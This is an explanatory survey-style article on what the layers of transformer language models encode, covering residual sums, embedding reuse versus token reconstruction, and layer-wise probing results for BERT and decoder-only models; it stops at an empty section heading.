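# What the Layers of a Transformer Language Model Carry: Reuse of the Embedding Layer, and Surface versus Syntactic Content

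## How a transformer carries a token through its layers

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them, and the model makes its predictions from the last layer's output. GPT2-XL, released in 2019, has 48 layers.

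In the sentence "The dog barks loudly", with each word treated as one token, some facts about "barks" follow from the string alone. Its token identity (which vocabulary item it is), its position as the third word, and the sentence's length of four words are all surface content. Syntactic content concerns grammatical structure: "barks" is a verb here, though it can also be a plural noun; its subject is "dog"; and "the dog" is a noun phrase. The two overlap in practice because most English words have one usual part of speech, so a word's category can be guessed fairly well from the word alone.

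Researchers have asked which layers carry surface content and which carry syntactic content. They have also asked whether the deep layers reuse a token's starting vector or rebuild the information it held. The second question arises from work such as *Not all layers are equally as important* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2023), which suggested that the last layer of its model draws on the starting vectors to recover surface information lost in earlier layers.

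### From word to prediction

The model begins by looking up "barks" in a table with one row for each token in its vocabulary. Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, write this table as a $V \times d$ matrix, where $V$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of each row. The row for "barks" is its embedding, and the table is the embedding layer, or layer 0. Training sets the values in the row, but afterwards the row is the same in every sentence, whether "barks" is a verb or a noun.

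Attention, the first of two steps in each layer, brings in context. An attention head computes a "value" vector at every position it can draw on, takes a weighted average of these vectors, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The weights depend on how well the vector at "barks" matches the vectors at the other positions. A head that puts most of its weight on "dog" brings information about the subject to the position of "barks". Each layer runs several heads in parallel, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic function of these heads as moving information from one token's vector to another's.

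The feed-forward step comes next. It is a small network, often called an MLP, that works on each position separately and transforms whatever is there, including what attention has just brought in. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out both steps. With the layers numbered from 1, their equations become:

$$a_l = \text{Attention}_l(\text{Norm}(h_{l-1})), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_{l-1} + a_l$$

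$$m_l = \text{MLP}_l(\text{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_l = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state, the vector for one token position after layer $l$, and $h_0$ is the embedding. Norm rescales a vector to a standard size before the step is applied to it.

After the last layer, the model normalises the hidden state once more and compares it with the unembedding table to give every vocabulary item a score. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Some models use the same table for embedding and unembedding, which is called tied embeddings, while others, such as the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3, learn two separate tables. Tying affects the question of whether hidden states return to the embedding, since in a tied model a deep hidden state can resemble a token's embedding simply because the model is about to output that token.

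### The residual sum

Each step adds its result to the old hidden state and leaves the old state in place. This addition is the residual connection. If $f_l$ stands for everything layer $l$ computes (that is, $a_l + m_l$, the layer output), the whole update is

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + f_l(h_{l-1}).$$

Substituting the update into itself gives $h_1 = h_0 + f_1(h_0)$, then $h_2 = h_0 + f_1(h_0) + f_2(h_1)$, and in general

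$$h_l = h_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{l} f_i(h_{i-1}).$$

The embedding of "barks" is therefore a term in the sum at every depth, with the same weight, 1, as every layer output. It also has a direct path to the output that passes through no layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that this path can express only which tokens tend to follow the current one, as "Obama" follows "Barack".

A weight of 1 does not guarantee that the embedding survives. Later layers can cancel it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove old content this way. Even without cancellation, the embedding can fade because every layer adds another vector to the hidden state. These additions increase the state's norm, or length, but normalisation removes that growth from the next layer's input. As *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) explains, the layer's computation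 therefore depends far more on the state's direction than on its scale. The embedding loses influence as its share of that direction shrinks.

The embedding's share of the running sum shrinks at a rate that depends on the angles between the vectors. Suppose a 12-layer model adds 24 step outputs to the embedding, and all 25 vectors have the same length and are at right angles to each other. By Pythagoras, their sum is five times as long as any one of them, and its cosine similarity with the embedding (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) is one fifth. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also assumes independent outputs and divides the running sum by the square root of the number of steps. This keeps the sum's length steady but doesn't change the embedding's share, because it shrinks the embedding along with everything else.

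The norm grows much faster when the layers' outputs point in similar directions. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that early in training, layer outputs point roughly along the original embedding, and the norm can then rise about linearly with depth. In its experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of a version built to avoid this growth. A growing norm makes dilution of the embedding likely but doesn't measure it, because vectors that all point along the embedding add up to a vector that still points along it.

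Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the residual stream norm in trained GPT2-XL grows by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly a factor of five overall. They favour the explanation that a layer, which receives only the normalised state, cannot easily cancel an old feature exactly but can easily overshadow it with a slightly larger new one. The norm fell with depth in some of the other models they checked, so exact cancellation may be easier than this explanation implies.

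Csordás and colleagues compared the size of each layer's output with that of the state it is added to in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio drops sharply around the middle of the network and recovers only in the last few layers. Much of the first half also adds vectors that point partly against the current state, which they interpret as erasing, while the second half mostly reinforces what is already there. They used ten mathematics problems, and their cosine measure misses new content orthogonal to the old. But if the pattern is general, the embedding should lose most of its share of the state in the first half, and the mixture should change more slowly in the second.

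All of this describes models that normalise the input to each step, the design known as pre-LN and the usual one today. The original transformer, and BERT after it, normalise after the addition instead:

$$h \leftarrow \text{Norm}(h + \text{step}(h)).$$

In this post-LN design the embedding goes through every rescaling, so its weight is no longer 1. *Transformers without Tears* (2019) likens the effect to a multiplier on the shortcut. When the step output is as long as the old state and at right angles to it, each normalisation multiplies the embedding's term by $1/\sqrt{2}$. Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, derive the same factor for the training signal travelling backward through the layers. After 24 steps the embedding's term has been multiplied by 1/4096, compared with 1/5 in the pre-LN example. Recent outputs weigh more because they have gone through fewer normalisations,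 as *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) observes. Trained networks may not follow this idealised arithmetic, but a finding about BERT does not automatically apply to a pre-LN model.

### What the training task asks of a position

A causal language model learns to predict the next token from the preceding ones. At the position of "barks", its input is "The dog barks", and it should give a high probability to "loudly". The model needs "barks" as evidence for predicting a different token, and it cannot yet determine any syntactic fact that depends on a later word.

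A masked language model learns to restore tokens from the context on both sides. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019) trains one by picking 15% of the tokens at random, replacing 80% of those with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaving the remaining 10% unchanged. The model must predict the original token at each picked position. When the token is unchanged, the correct answer is the input itself, so masked training favors keeping token identity up to the top layer, or recovering it there, much more than causal training does.

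Voita and colleagues note that a hidden state is used both for the prediction at its own position and as a source of information for the states at other positions. A causal model may therefore keep the identity of "barks" readable for several layers because the position of "loudly" will use it, even though the model is predicting a different token at "barks".

### Present, readable, used

The claim that a layer "contains" the part of speech of "barks" can mean that the information is present, that a simple classifier can read it, or that the model uses it, and different evidence supports each of these meanings.

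Saying that a layer contains information about the input is the weakest claim, and it hardly distinguishes one layer from another. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a causal transformer with randomly initialised weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts lead to different final hidden states with probability one. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm recovers the exact input text from the hidden states of a single layer. It works from left to right, trying vocabulary items at each position until one, combined with the tokens already recovered, produces the observed state. Rounding numbers to low precision could in principle make two states identical, but for practical purposes every layer retains the whole input.

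Being there is little help if nothing simple can get at it. An encrypted document holds as much information about its topic as the plain text does, an example that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use to argue for a different quantity, usable information. The researcher fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed functions, for instance linear classifiers, and asks how far the best of them reduces the uncertainty about a property $Y$ given a representation $R$:

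$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid R).$$

The first term is the uncertainty without $R$, and the second is the uncertainty with it. Unlike ordinary information, this quantity can increase as a sentence passes through the network, because computation can make a fact easier to read. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states of a frozen model. A statement such as "syntax is strongest in the middle layers" normally means that probes can read syntax best from those layers.

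The probe is trained separately from the model. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) stresses that a successful probe shows a correlation between hidden states and a property, but does not show that the model uses the property to make predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested for use by removing a property from the hidden states and checking whether the model's word predictions changed. It found that high probe accuracy does not guarantee a change.

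Recent models show the same gap. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on the last layer using only trials that the model had answered wrongly. In one condition, the probe picked out the right answer 73.9% of the time, about 37 times chance. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used a linear method to recover a concept's parent category from the hidden states of all four models it studied. Editing the states along the directions this method found shifted the predictions of two Llama models considerably, but often shifted those of Qwen3 14B only weakly.

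### Reuse and reconstruction

Suppose a probe identifies "barks" easily at layer 1, poorly at layer 8 and easily again at layer 12. One possible cause is reuse, in which a deep layer takes the information directly from the embedding. In a standard transformer, the only direct connection is the residual sum, so the layer has to isolate the embedding term that remains in $h_l$ and amplify it. Some modified transformers add an embedding shortcut, an extra connection that feeds the embedding, or a vector computed from it alone, into a later layer.

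The other possible cause is that the deep layers reconstruct information that had become weaker, for example from the surrounding words. The words in "The dog ... loudly" make a verb for a dog's noise likely. Attention may also have copied the identity of "barks" to the position of "loudly" in an early layer and retrieved it later. This is also reconstruction, because the deep layer gets the information from other positions' hidden states and not from the embedding.

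Reuse of the embedding and reconstruction from the neighbouring words lead to the same result on an intact sentence, so the probe's curve is not enough to distinguish them. Altering the input can separate the two causes: if the masked training procedure replaces "barks" with the random word "table", reuse would bring back "table", whereas reconstruction would point to "barks" or a similar verb. Another way to separate them is to cut or add a connection to the embedding and measure the effect.

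### Weighted sums of layers

The residual sum gives every earlier layer output the same weight. Many studies replace it, or supplement it, with a sum in which the weights are learned:

$$s = \sum_{i=0}^{n} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{w_i}}{\sum_{j=0}^{n} e^{w_j}}.$$

Each $v_i$ is the vector from one layer, with $v_0$ the embedding, and each $w_i$ is a number that training adjusts. The formula on the right is the softmax, which makes the weights positive and sum to 1, so one layer can gain weight only if others lose it. For example, raw numbers of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

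Either a probe or the model itself can learn these mixing weights. To get probe mixing weights, researchers freeze a finished model and train a probe to find the blend of its layers that best predicts, say, part of speech. The model learns in-model mixing weights during pretraining, and they determine the input to each layer. *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) uses in-model weights to compute every layer's input as a softmax-weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layer outputs. A large probe weight on the embedding shows that the embedding helped the probe make its prediction, while a large in-model weight on the embedding changes the input a deep layer receives.

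## Probing one layer at a time for surface and syntactic content

The most direct way to find out what each layer carries is to test the layers separately. A researcher freezes a trained model, runs labelled sentences through it and saves the hidden states after every layer. They then train one small classifier per layer, all with the same design and labels, and score each one on new sentences. A 12-layer model yields twelve scores, or thirteen with the embedding layer. Apart from random variation in training, any difference between the scores must come from the hidden states.

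Most of the early work used BERT, the masked language model that Google released in 2018. BERT is several generations old, and its results matter now mainly because later work has tested the conclusions drawn from them.

### Ten tasks on BERT

In *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019) tested each of BERT-base's 12 layers on ten sentence-level tasks, which they grouped as surface, syntactic or semantic. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

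| Task | Group | Layer 1 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | surface | 93.9 | 96.2 (layer 3) | 69.5 |
| Which listed word the sentence contains | surface | 24.9 | 69.8 (layer 4) | 49.1 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | syntactic | 35.9 | 41.3 (layer 6) | 34.7 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | syntactic | 63.6 | 84.1 (layer 7) | 76.5 |
| Two neighbouring words in the wrong order | syntactic | 50.3 | 87.0 (layer 9) | 86.4 |
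| Tense of the main clause | semantic | 82.2 | 90.0 (layer 9) | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | semantic | 77.6 | 88.1 (layer 6) | 84.0 |
| Number of the object | semantic | 76.7 | 82.2 (layer 7) | 78.7 |
| A random noun or verb in place of the original | semantic | 49.9 | 65.2 (layer 12) | 65.2 |
| Two coordinated clauses in the wrong order | semantic | 53.9 | 78.7 (layer 9) | 74.9 |

Jawahar and colleagues concluded that BERT has surface information in its bottom layers, syntactic information in the middle and semantic information at the top. Their results clearly support the claim about surface information, since performance on both surface tasks peaks by layer 4 and then falls by 20 points or more. Performance on the syntactic tasks peaks between layers 6 and 9.

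The word-content scores are harder to interpret because all of these probes used the vector of a special marker that BERT places at the start of every input. The marker's embedding is the same for every sentence, so it can get information about the words only through attention. The 24.9% at layer 1 therefore shows how little of that information has reached the marker by then, not that the word positions lack token identity. The score also falls to 42.8% at layer 11 and rises to 49.1% at layer 12. A return to the input tokens at the top of the model could produce this rise, but this is one task on one vector, and the score doesn't show what caused the increase.

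Jawahar and colleagues ran the same tasks on a BERT with random weights. At layer 12, the untrained model scored about 91% on sentence length, 21 points more than the trained one, so depth alone doesn't erase information about sentence length. They suggest that training makes the model store more complex information and less about sentence length. On the sequence of top-level phrases, the trained model led by nearly 40 points in the upper half of its layers, but on tree depth its lead never exceeded 13 points.

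The evidence for the semantic part of the conclusion is weaker. Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky (2020) called this part surprising in their survey of the BERT literature, *A Primer in BERTology*, because only one of the five semantic tasks did best at the last layer. The other four peaked between layers 6 and 9, the same range as the syntactic tasks.

Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, quantified this objection. They ranked the three groups 1, 2 and 3 and measured how well that ranking agrees with the best layers, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and around 0 for unrelated orders. Over all ten tasks τ was 0.596. Without the two surface tasks it was 0.269, and when they forced each task to take a different layer it fell to 0.049, so only the surface tasks can be told apart from the others by their best layers.

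Part of the problem is how the tasks are grouped. Niu and colleagues agree with a reviewer that tense and number are arguably grammatical. If the three tasks that test them move to the syntactic group, the two remaining semantic tasks peak at layers 9 and 12. Jawahar's order then looks better, but the claim about semantics rests on only two tasks.

The best layer is also an unreliable measure. The tense score stays within 0.3 points between layers 6 and 11, so a slightly different training run could move the peak by several layers. To see how much such results vary, Niu and colleagues built a probe called GridLoc, which learns attention weights for the token positions and layers of each sentence, and trained it with 20 random seeds. The layer with the most attention varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of roughly a layer or more in eight of the ten tasks. The order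 of the tasks was much as before, with a τ of 0.503 with the surface tasks included and 0.134 without them. GridLoc's attention to token positions was much more consistent. The probe for subject number, for instance, attends to the subject noun, and in most tasks GridLoc focuses on the same token at every layer.

### Trees, tags and phrases

Sentence-level tasks test grammar rather loosely. The structural probe, which Hewitt and Manning introduced in 2019, looks for the whole syntax tree. In "The dog near the gate barks", the words "dog" and "barks" are four places apart in the string but only one step apart in the tree, because "dog" is the subject of "barks". The probe learns a single matrix $B$ such that

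$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \approx \text{number of tree steps between words } i \text{ and } j.$$

Connecting the closest words then gives a tree, and the usual score is the share of its links that match the human annotation. A second version uses the squared length of $Bh_i$ to predict how deep word $i$ sits in the tree. The probe is linear, so it can only stretch, rotate or discard directions already in the hidden states. Rogers and colleagues report that the probe recovered tree depth best from layers 6 to 9 of BERT-base and layers 14 to 19 of BERT-large, which has 24 layers. In both models, these layers start at or just past the middle.

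Subject-verb agreement is a sharper test, because a surface cue can lead to the wrong answer. Jawahar and colleagues masked the verb and used a probe to predict whether it should be singular or plural. When no noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, the probe was 90.9% accurate at layer 1 and 95.7% at layer 8. With one such noun, accuracy fell to 75.7% at layer 8 and to 40.4% at layer 1, which is worse than guessing and what one would expect if the probe was relying on the nearest noun. With four such nouns, no layer reached 50%. The middle layers therefore add something that the low layers lack, but the difference is small when no such noun intervenes.

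The evidence on simpler grammatical categories conflicts. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, place part-of-speech tagging first when they order tasks by depth. Jawahar and colleagues also found information about phrase types low in the model. They represented each phrase by its first and last hidden states, used an algorithm to sort the phrases into ten clusters, and compared the clusters with the true phrase types. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the match was 0.38 at layer 1 and 0.16 at layer 11. But Rogers and colleagues cite probing experiments by Liu and others (2019) in which tagging and phrase detection both worked best in the middle layers of BERT-base and BERT-large. Rogers and colleagues point out that the three studies used different sets of tasks.

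The difference in methods may also explain some of the conflict. A clustering algorithm uses no labels, so it groups vectors by their largest differences. In the low layers, those differences come mostly from the words themselves, which can indicate phrase type (a phrase that begins with "to" is usually of one type). A trained probe can detect a small difference that clustering would miss. Phrase type could therefore dominate the low layers and still be easiest for a probe to predict from the middle layers.

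### Whether the probe has learned the task itself

A probe that scores well may have found the property in the hidden states, or it may have memorised which words go with which labels. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, the control task. The researcher gives every word form a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains an identical probe on these labels. No grammatical information can help with random labels, so the probe can succeed only by recognising the word and remembering its label. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

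$$\text{Sel}_l = \text{Acc}_l^{\text{real}} - \text{Acc}_l^{\text{control}}.$$

A part-of-speech probe that reaches 95% accuracy on the real labels and 90% on the random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points, so much of its accuracy could come from memorizing a label for each word.

Another answer is to do without a trained probe. Aoyama and Schneider (2022), in *Probe-Less Probing of BERT's Layer-Wise Linguistic Knowledge with Masked Word Prediction*, examined BERT's predictions for masked words layer by layer. They found the same broad layering as the probing studies, so the layering isn't purely a product of classifier training. They also found that the layers carrying syntactic and semantic information differ by word category, which an average over all words would hide.

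Minimum description length probing (Voita and Titov, 2020) keeps the classifier but changes how it is scored. Suppose one person has the hidden states and labels and wants to send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. With $N$ examples and $K$ possible labels, sending them without a model takes $N \log_2 K$ bits. If the hidden states make the labels predictable, a shared classifier can shorten the message, but the bits needed to arrive at that classifier also count toward the total.

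In the version called online coding, the sender transmits the first small block of labels at full price. Both sides train the same classifier on that block, use its probabilities to encode the next block, retrain on everything so far, and continue. With $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$ as the points where the blocks end, the total is

$$\text{MDL} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right),$$

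where $\theta_i$ is the classifier trained on the first $t_i$ examples. A classifier that needs a lot of data before it predicts well pays for its early mistakes. The score therefore rewards a property that is easy to extract, where final accuracy rewards only the end result. To compare datasets of different sizes, researchers divide the full price by the actual one:

$$\text{compression} = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}.$$

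A compression of 1 means that the hidden states didn't help at all.

### BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA

Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021) used this score in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* to compare three models with the same depth but different training tasks. BERT predicts masked tokens. XLNet predicts the tokens of a text in a shuffled order. For ELECTRA, a separate generator fills in masked positions, and ELECTRA judges whether each token is the original or a replacement, so it never has to predict a token's identity.

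The five probing tasks were labelling grammatical dependencies (such as "object"), entity types, semantic roles (who did what to whom), coreference (whether two expressions refer to the same thing) and relations between nouns. For each model, Fayyaz and colleagues averaged the layer numbers, weighted by compression score, and called the result a centre of gravity. They concluded that linguistic content is found in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA than in BERT.

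The individual layer scores make the difference look smaller. On dependencies they give centres of about 6.1 for XLNet, 6.5 for BERT and 6.7 for ELECTRA, where a perfectly flat curve over layers 0 to 12 would give 6.0. The best layers, with their compression in brackets, are these:

| Task | XLNet | BERT | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 6 (14.1) | 8 (15.3) | 8 (16.2) |
| Entity types | 4 (15.5) | 9 (16.9) | 6 (16.9) |
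| Semantic roles | 4 (13.3) | 7 (13.9) | 7 (14.4) |
| Coreference | 9 (4.0) | 9 (4.6) | 10 (5.9) |
| Relations | 10 (3.0) | 9 (3.0) | 8 (3.4) |

ELECTRA peaks later than BERT only on coreference. On entity types it peaks three layers earlier, and its centre of gravity is also slightly earlier. The models differ more clearly in how much compression they lose after the peak. On dependencies, ELECTRA's last layer keeps 84% of its best compression, BERT's 73% and XLNet's 51%.

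Fayyaz and colleagues explain the pattern by the training task. BERT and XLNet must output tokens, which they regard as a surface task, so the last layers have to turn a context-rich vector back into something close to a particular word, losing some linguistic content in the process. ELECTRA is trained to detect words that don't fit their surroundings, which requires context up to the last layer. They offer this as a hypothesis, and it explains ELECTRA's results better than it explains the large gap between BERT and XLNet, since both predict tokens. If it is right, the same process causes both the decline of grammatical information and the recovery of token identity in BERT's top layers.

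### What the embedding already gives away

In the same experiment, a probe on BERT's layer 0, the input vectors before any layer has run, reaches a compression of 5.99 on dependencies. With 49 possible labels, that means about 0.94 bits per label instead of 5.6, a reduction of 83%. The best layer gives a reduction of 93%. Some of the reduction at layer 0 comes from certain labels being common, and BERT's input also includes the word's position. Still, most of what looks like syntactic content in the middle of BERT is available from the input vectors of the two words involved.

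This affects which layer appears to be the peak. The embedding of "barks" is enough to guess that it is a verb, and the context is needed only to be sure. If the identity of "barks" becomes harder to decode in deeper layers, the score for its part of speech may fall too, even in a layer that has used the context to classify it as a verb.

Conditional probing separates the two contributions. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues took the measure of usable information, which Xu and others had introduced in 2020, and added a baseline $B$, here the embedding:

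$$I_\mathcal{V}(R \to Y \mid B) = H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B) - H_\mathcal{V}(Y \mid B, R).$$

One probe gets the embedding alone, and another gets the embedding together with the hidden state $R$ from some layer. The difference in their performance measures what that layer adds to the word itself. By this measure, part of speech was accessible at deeper layers than ordinary probing had suggested. This may also help explain why studies disagree about which layers carry tagging information, since a study that counts much of the information in the word itself toward a layer's score will tend to place tagging in the lower layers.

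### Decoder-only models

Most current language models are decoder-only (causal) models like GPT and Llama. In these models, the finding that surface content is concentrated in the early layers holds up better than the finding that syntax is concentrated in the middle layers.

Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 models, 21 of them decoder-only, including versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. At every layer they tried to predict a word's lexeme ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense or plural). On English, a linear probe recovered the lexeme with an accuracy of 0.8 to 1.0 in the lowest layers. Accuracy fell with depth, though less in the larger decoder-only models than in BERT and its relatives. On Turkish, lexeme accuracy averaged over the models tested fell from 0.95 to 0.25 with depth. Accuracy for inflection stayed between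 about 0.9 and 1.0 across the layers of the English models.

Selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for inflection but close to zero for the lexeme. Li and Subramani take the low lexeme selectivity as a sign that the high lexeme scores come mostly from surface correlations. This matters less for comparing layers, because the control task can only be solved by recognising the word, which is also nearly all that lexeme prediction requires. Both accuracies therefore depend on how easily the word can be identified from the hidden states. A more serious caveat, which they also raise, is that there are far more lexemes than inflections, so the lexeme task is harder and its accuracy may fall first when the hidden states change.

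They also compared the hidden states with the outputs of attention alone. In the middle layers, lexeme accuracy was about 0.2 to 0.4 from the attention outputs and 0.6 to 0.9 from the hidden states. This is consistent with the residual connection carrying forward most of the information about the current word, while attention brings in other information.

The flat curve for inflection is weak evidence against a middle-layer peak for syntax, because inflection is partly surface content. A probe can detect an ending such as "-ed" from the word itself, without any sentence structure. Syntax trees are a better test. *Gated Tree Cross-Attention for Checkpoint-Compatible Syntax Injection in Decoder-Only LLMs* (2026) applied a structural probe to every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, using 3,000 annotated sentences, before and after extra training on syntactic structure. The training made trees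 easier to recover mainly in the lower and upper layers. This may be because the middle layers had the least room to improve, or because the method acts more on the outer layers.

Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026), in *The Grammar of Transformers*, reviewed 337 papers on syntax in transformer language models, 56 of which used probes to locate it. These studies most often pointed to the middle layers. They typically described syntax as stronger there, not as confined to those layers, and they didn't agree on where "middle" ends and "upper" begins. The review also draws heavily on old models. BERT and its variants supply 58% of all its results, and only 13% of the papers compare causal models with bidirectional ones, so the evidence that syntax peaks in the middle layers still comes largely from BERT.

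More direct work on recent models partly supports this order. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, describe an emerging consensus that large language models process syntax before semantics. They average the vectors of sentences that share a structure and treat the average as the syntactic part, instead of training classifiers. They say their results only partially confirm the consensus. Graichen and colleagues likewise favor a gradual change with much overlap over a strict sequence of stages. In a decoder-only model, then, we can expect the word itself to be most readable in early layers and sentence structure to become readable later, without a clear boundary between the two.

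### From readable to used

These curves don't show which layer's syntax the model relies on. Amnesic probing, the method of Elazar and colleagues, tests this by deletion. A linear classifier learns to predict a property, such as part of speech, from the hidden states. The researcher removes the directions that the classifier uses, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing. If this harms the model's word predictions more than removing the same number of random directions does, the model was using the property. Rogers and colleagues note that, by this test, BERT uses part of speech.

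*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared syntactic probes with targeted grammar tests on 32 open-weight models. How well a probe could read syntax from a model did not predict how well that model did on the tests.

Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, traced the gap to particular layers. They used sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave", where John is to leave, and "John told Mary to leave", where Mary is. Choosing the noun nearest to "leave" works for "told" but not for "promised". On "promised" sentences, a linear probe on Qwen3-14B Instruct identified the right person every time, while the model itself picked the right paraphrase in 58% of cases. Probe accuracy in the Qwen3 models stayed high through the final layers, so the failures can't be explained by the models losing the information late.

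The set has only 48 items in three languages, and the reported probe scores are the best across all layers, which biases them upward. Lu and colleagues also tested the probes on verbs absent from their training data, to check whether they had only learned that "promise" goes with the first noun. The probe for the 14B model still worked on sentences of the "promised" type. In the six smaller models, the probe's success depended largely on the particular verb, so the apparent knowledge of sentence structure was mostly token identity.

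They then used activation patching to find the layer that matters to the answer. They replaced a hidden state at one layer with the state from another run and checked whether the answer changed. In the base models, patching restored the right answer most effectively at the layer where the probe did best. After instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, the most effective layer was about ten layers deeper. Patching there raised accuracy on questions of the "promised" type by 37 percentage points, whereas pushing the hidden states along the direction the probe had found had no effect.

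## Measuring how much of the input token survives at each depth

Token identity is the surface property to track when asking whether deep layers reuse the embedding or rebuild what it held, because the embedding fully determines it. Several studies have tried to identify the input token from the hidden state after each layer. Some find that much of the token's identity is lost by the top layer, while others find that all of it remains. The results differ mostly because some methods can detect far more of the information in a hidden state than others.

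### One architecture, three training tasks

Voita and colleagues compared models trained for translation, causal language modelling and masked language modelling, keeping nearly everything else the same. Each model had six layers and hidden states of 512 numbers, started from the same weights, and was trained on the same English text from a translation dataset. In the translation model, they studied only the encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. The findings held across two language pairs, several dataset sizes and different initialisations.

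At each layer they collected the hidden states for five million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. The k-means algorithm then sorted these states into 10,000 clusters of nearby vectors. With each state reduced to its cluster number $C$, they could estimate how much that number reveals about the token $X$:

$$I(X;C) = H(X) - H(X \mid C).$$

This is the mutual information between token and cluster. The first term is the uncertainty about the token, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once the cluster is known. If the 1,000 tokens were equally common, $H(X)$ would be about 10 bits. If each cluster held only one kind of token, knowing the cluster would remove all of this uncertainty. A cluster split evenly between "is" and "was" would leave one bit of uncertainty about each of its members.

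In the causal model, the estimate fell steadily from the bottom layer to the top. It also fell in the translation encoder, but much less, which makes sense because the translation depends on the exact source words. In the masked model, which received intact sentences for this test, it fell at first and then recovered in the top two layers.

Voita and colleagues attribute this recovery to the surrounding words. Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the layer below, so together they cannot hold more information about the input than the layer below did. But a single position can gain information, because attention brings it in from other positions. Voita and colleagues call the first phase context encoding and the second token reconstruction.

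### What a rise in the estimate can mean

That argument holds for true mutual information, but the cluster estimate can rise without any new information. Suppose the states of "is" and "was" always differ by the same short vector, while context spreads the states of both words widely in other directions. K-means groups the states by the large differences, so its clusters mix the two words, even though a linear probe could separate them perfectly. If the next layer lengthens the short vector enough, the clusters separate the two words and the estimate rises.

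*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) identified this problem in earlier work that sorted activations into bins. In a deterministic network with strictly monotone activation functions, the true mutual information between the input and a layer cannot fluctuate, so the changes that earlier studies reported were changes in how tightly the states clustered. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of such studies, also concludes that geometric effects such as shrinking and clustering influence binned estimates. The same objection applies to k-means clusters, which are a kind of bin.

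Voita and colleagues acknowledged that mutual information is hard to estimate in many dimensions, and checked their result another way. They took 100 word types and mixed 1,000 states of each with 9,000 states of the ten tokens with the most similar embeddings. For "is", these included "are", "was" and "were". They then counted how many of a state's nearest neighbours belonged to the same token. The curves looked very similar to the first curves, so the fall and return do not depend on using k-means. But nearest neighbours also depend on distances between vectors, so this check can't distinguish new information from amplified old information.

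Their test with altered input is more informative because it used only positions where a random token had replaced the original, so the input and the correct answer differed. In the masked model, information about the replacement fell with depth, while information about the original rose. The original token was not in the input at that position, so the model must have inferred it from the context.

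This shows that the upper layers can reconstruct a token, but it doesn't prove that they do so when the token is intact. A random word usually clashes with its sentence, which can lead the model to discard it. Since an intact word fits, the top layers could combine the context with whatever remains of the embedding and produce the same curve. Charpentier and Samuel's suggestion that the last layer of their masked model goes back to the starting vectors is therefore compatible with the curve's fall and return on intact text.

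The same experiments link the return of token identity to the loss of other content. In the masked model, the identity of neighbouring words mattered increasingly to a state's position relative to other states up to layer 2, then mattered less. The importance of CCG supertags, detailed grammatical labels that specify what a word can combine with on its left and right, also declined in the higher layers. This fits Fayyaz and colleagues' view that BERT's top layers lose some grammatical information because they have to predict tokens. The causal model first built up the part of the supertag that concerns the preceding words, then lost it as information about the following words formed.

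### Recovering BERT's input tokens

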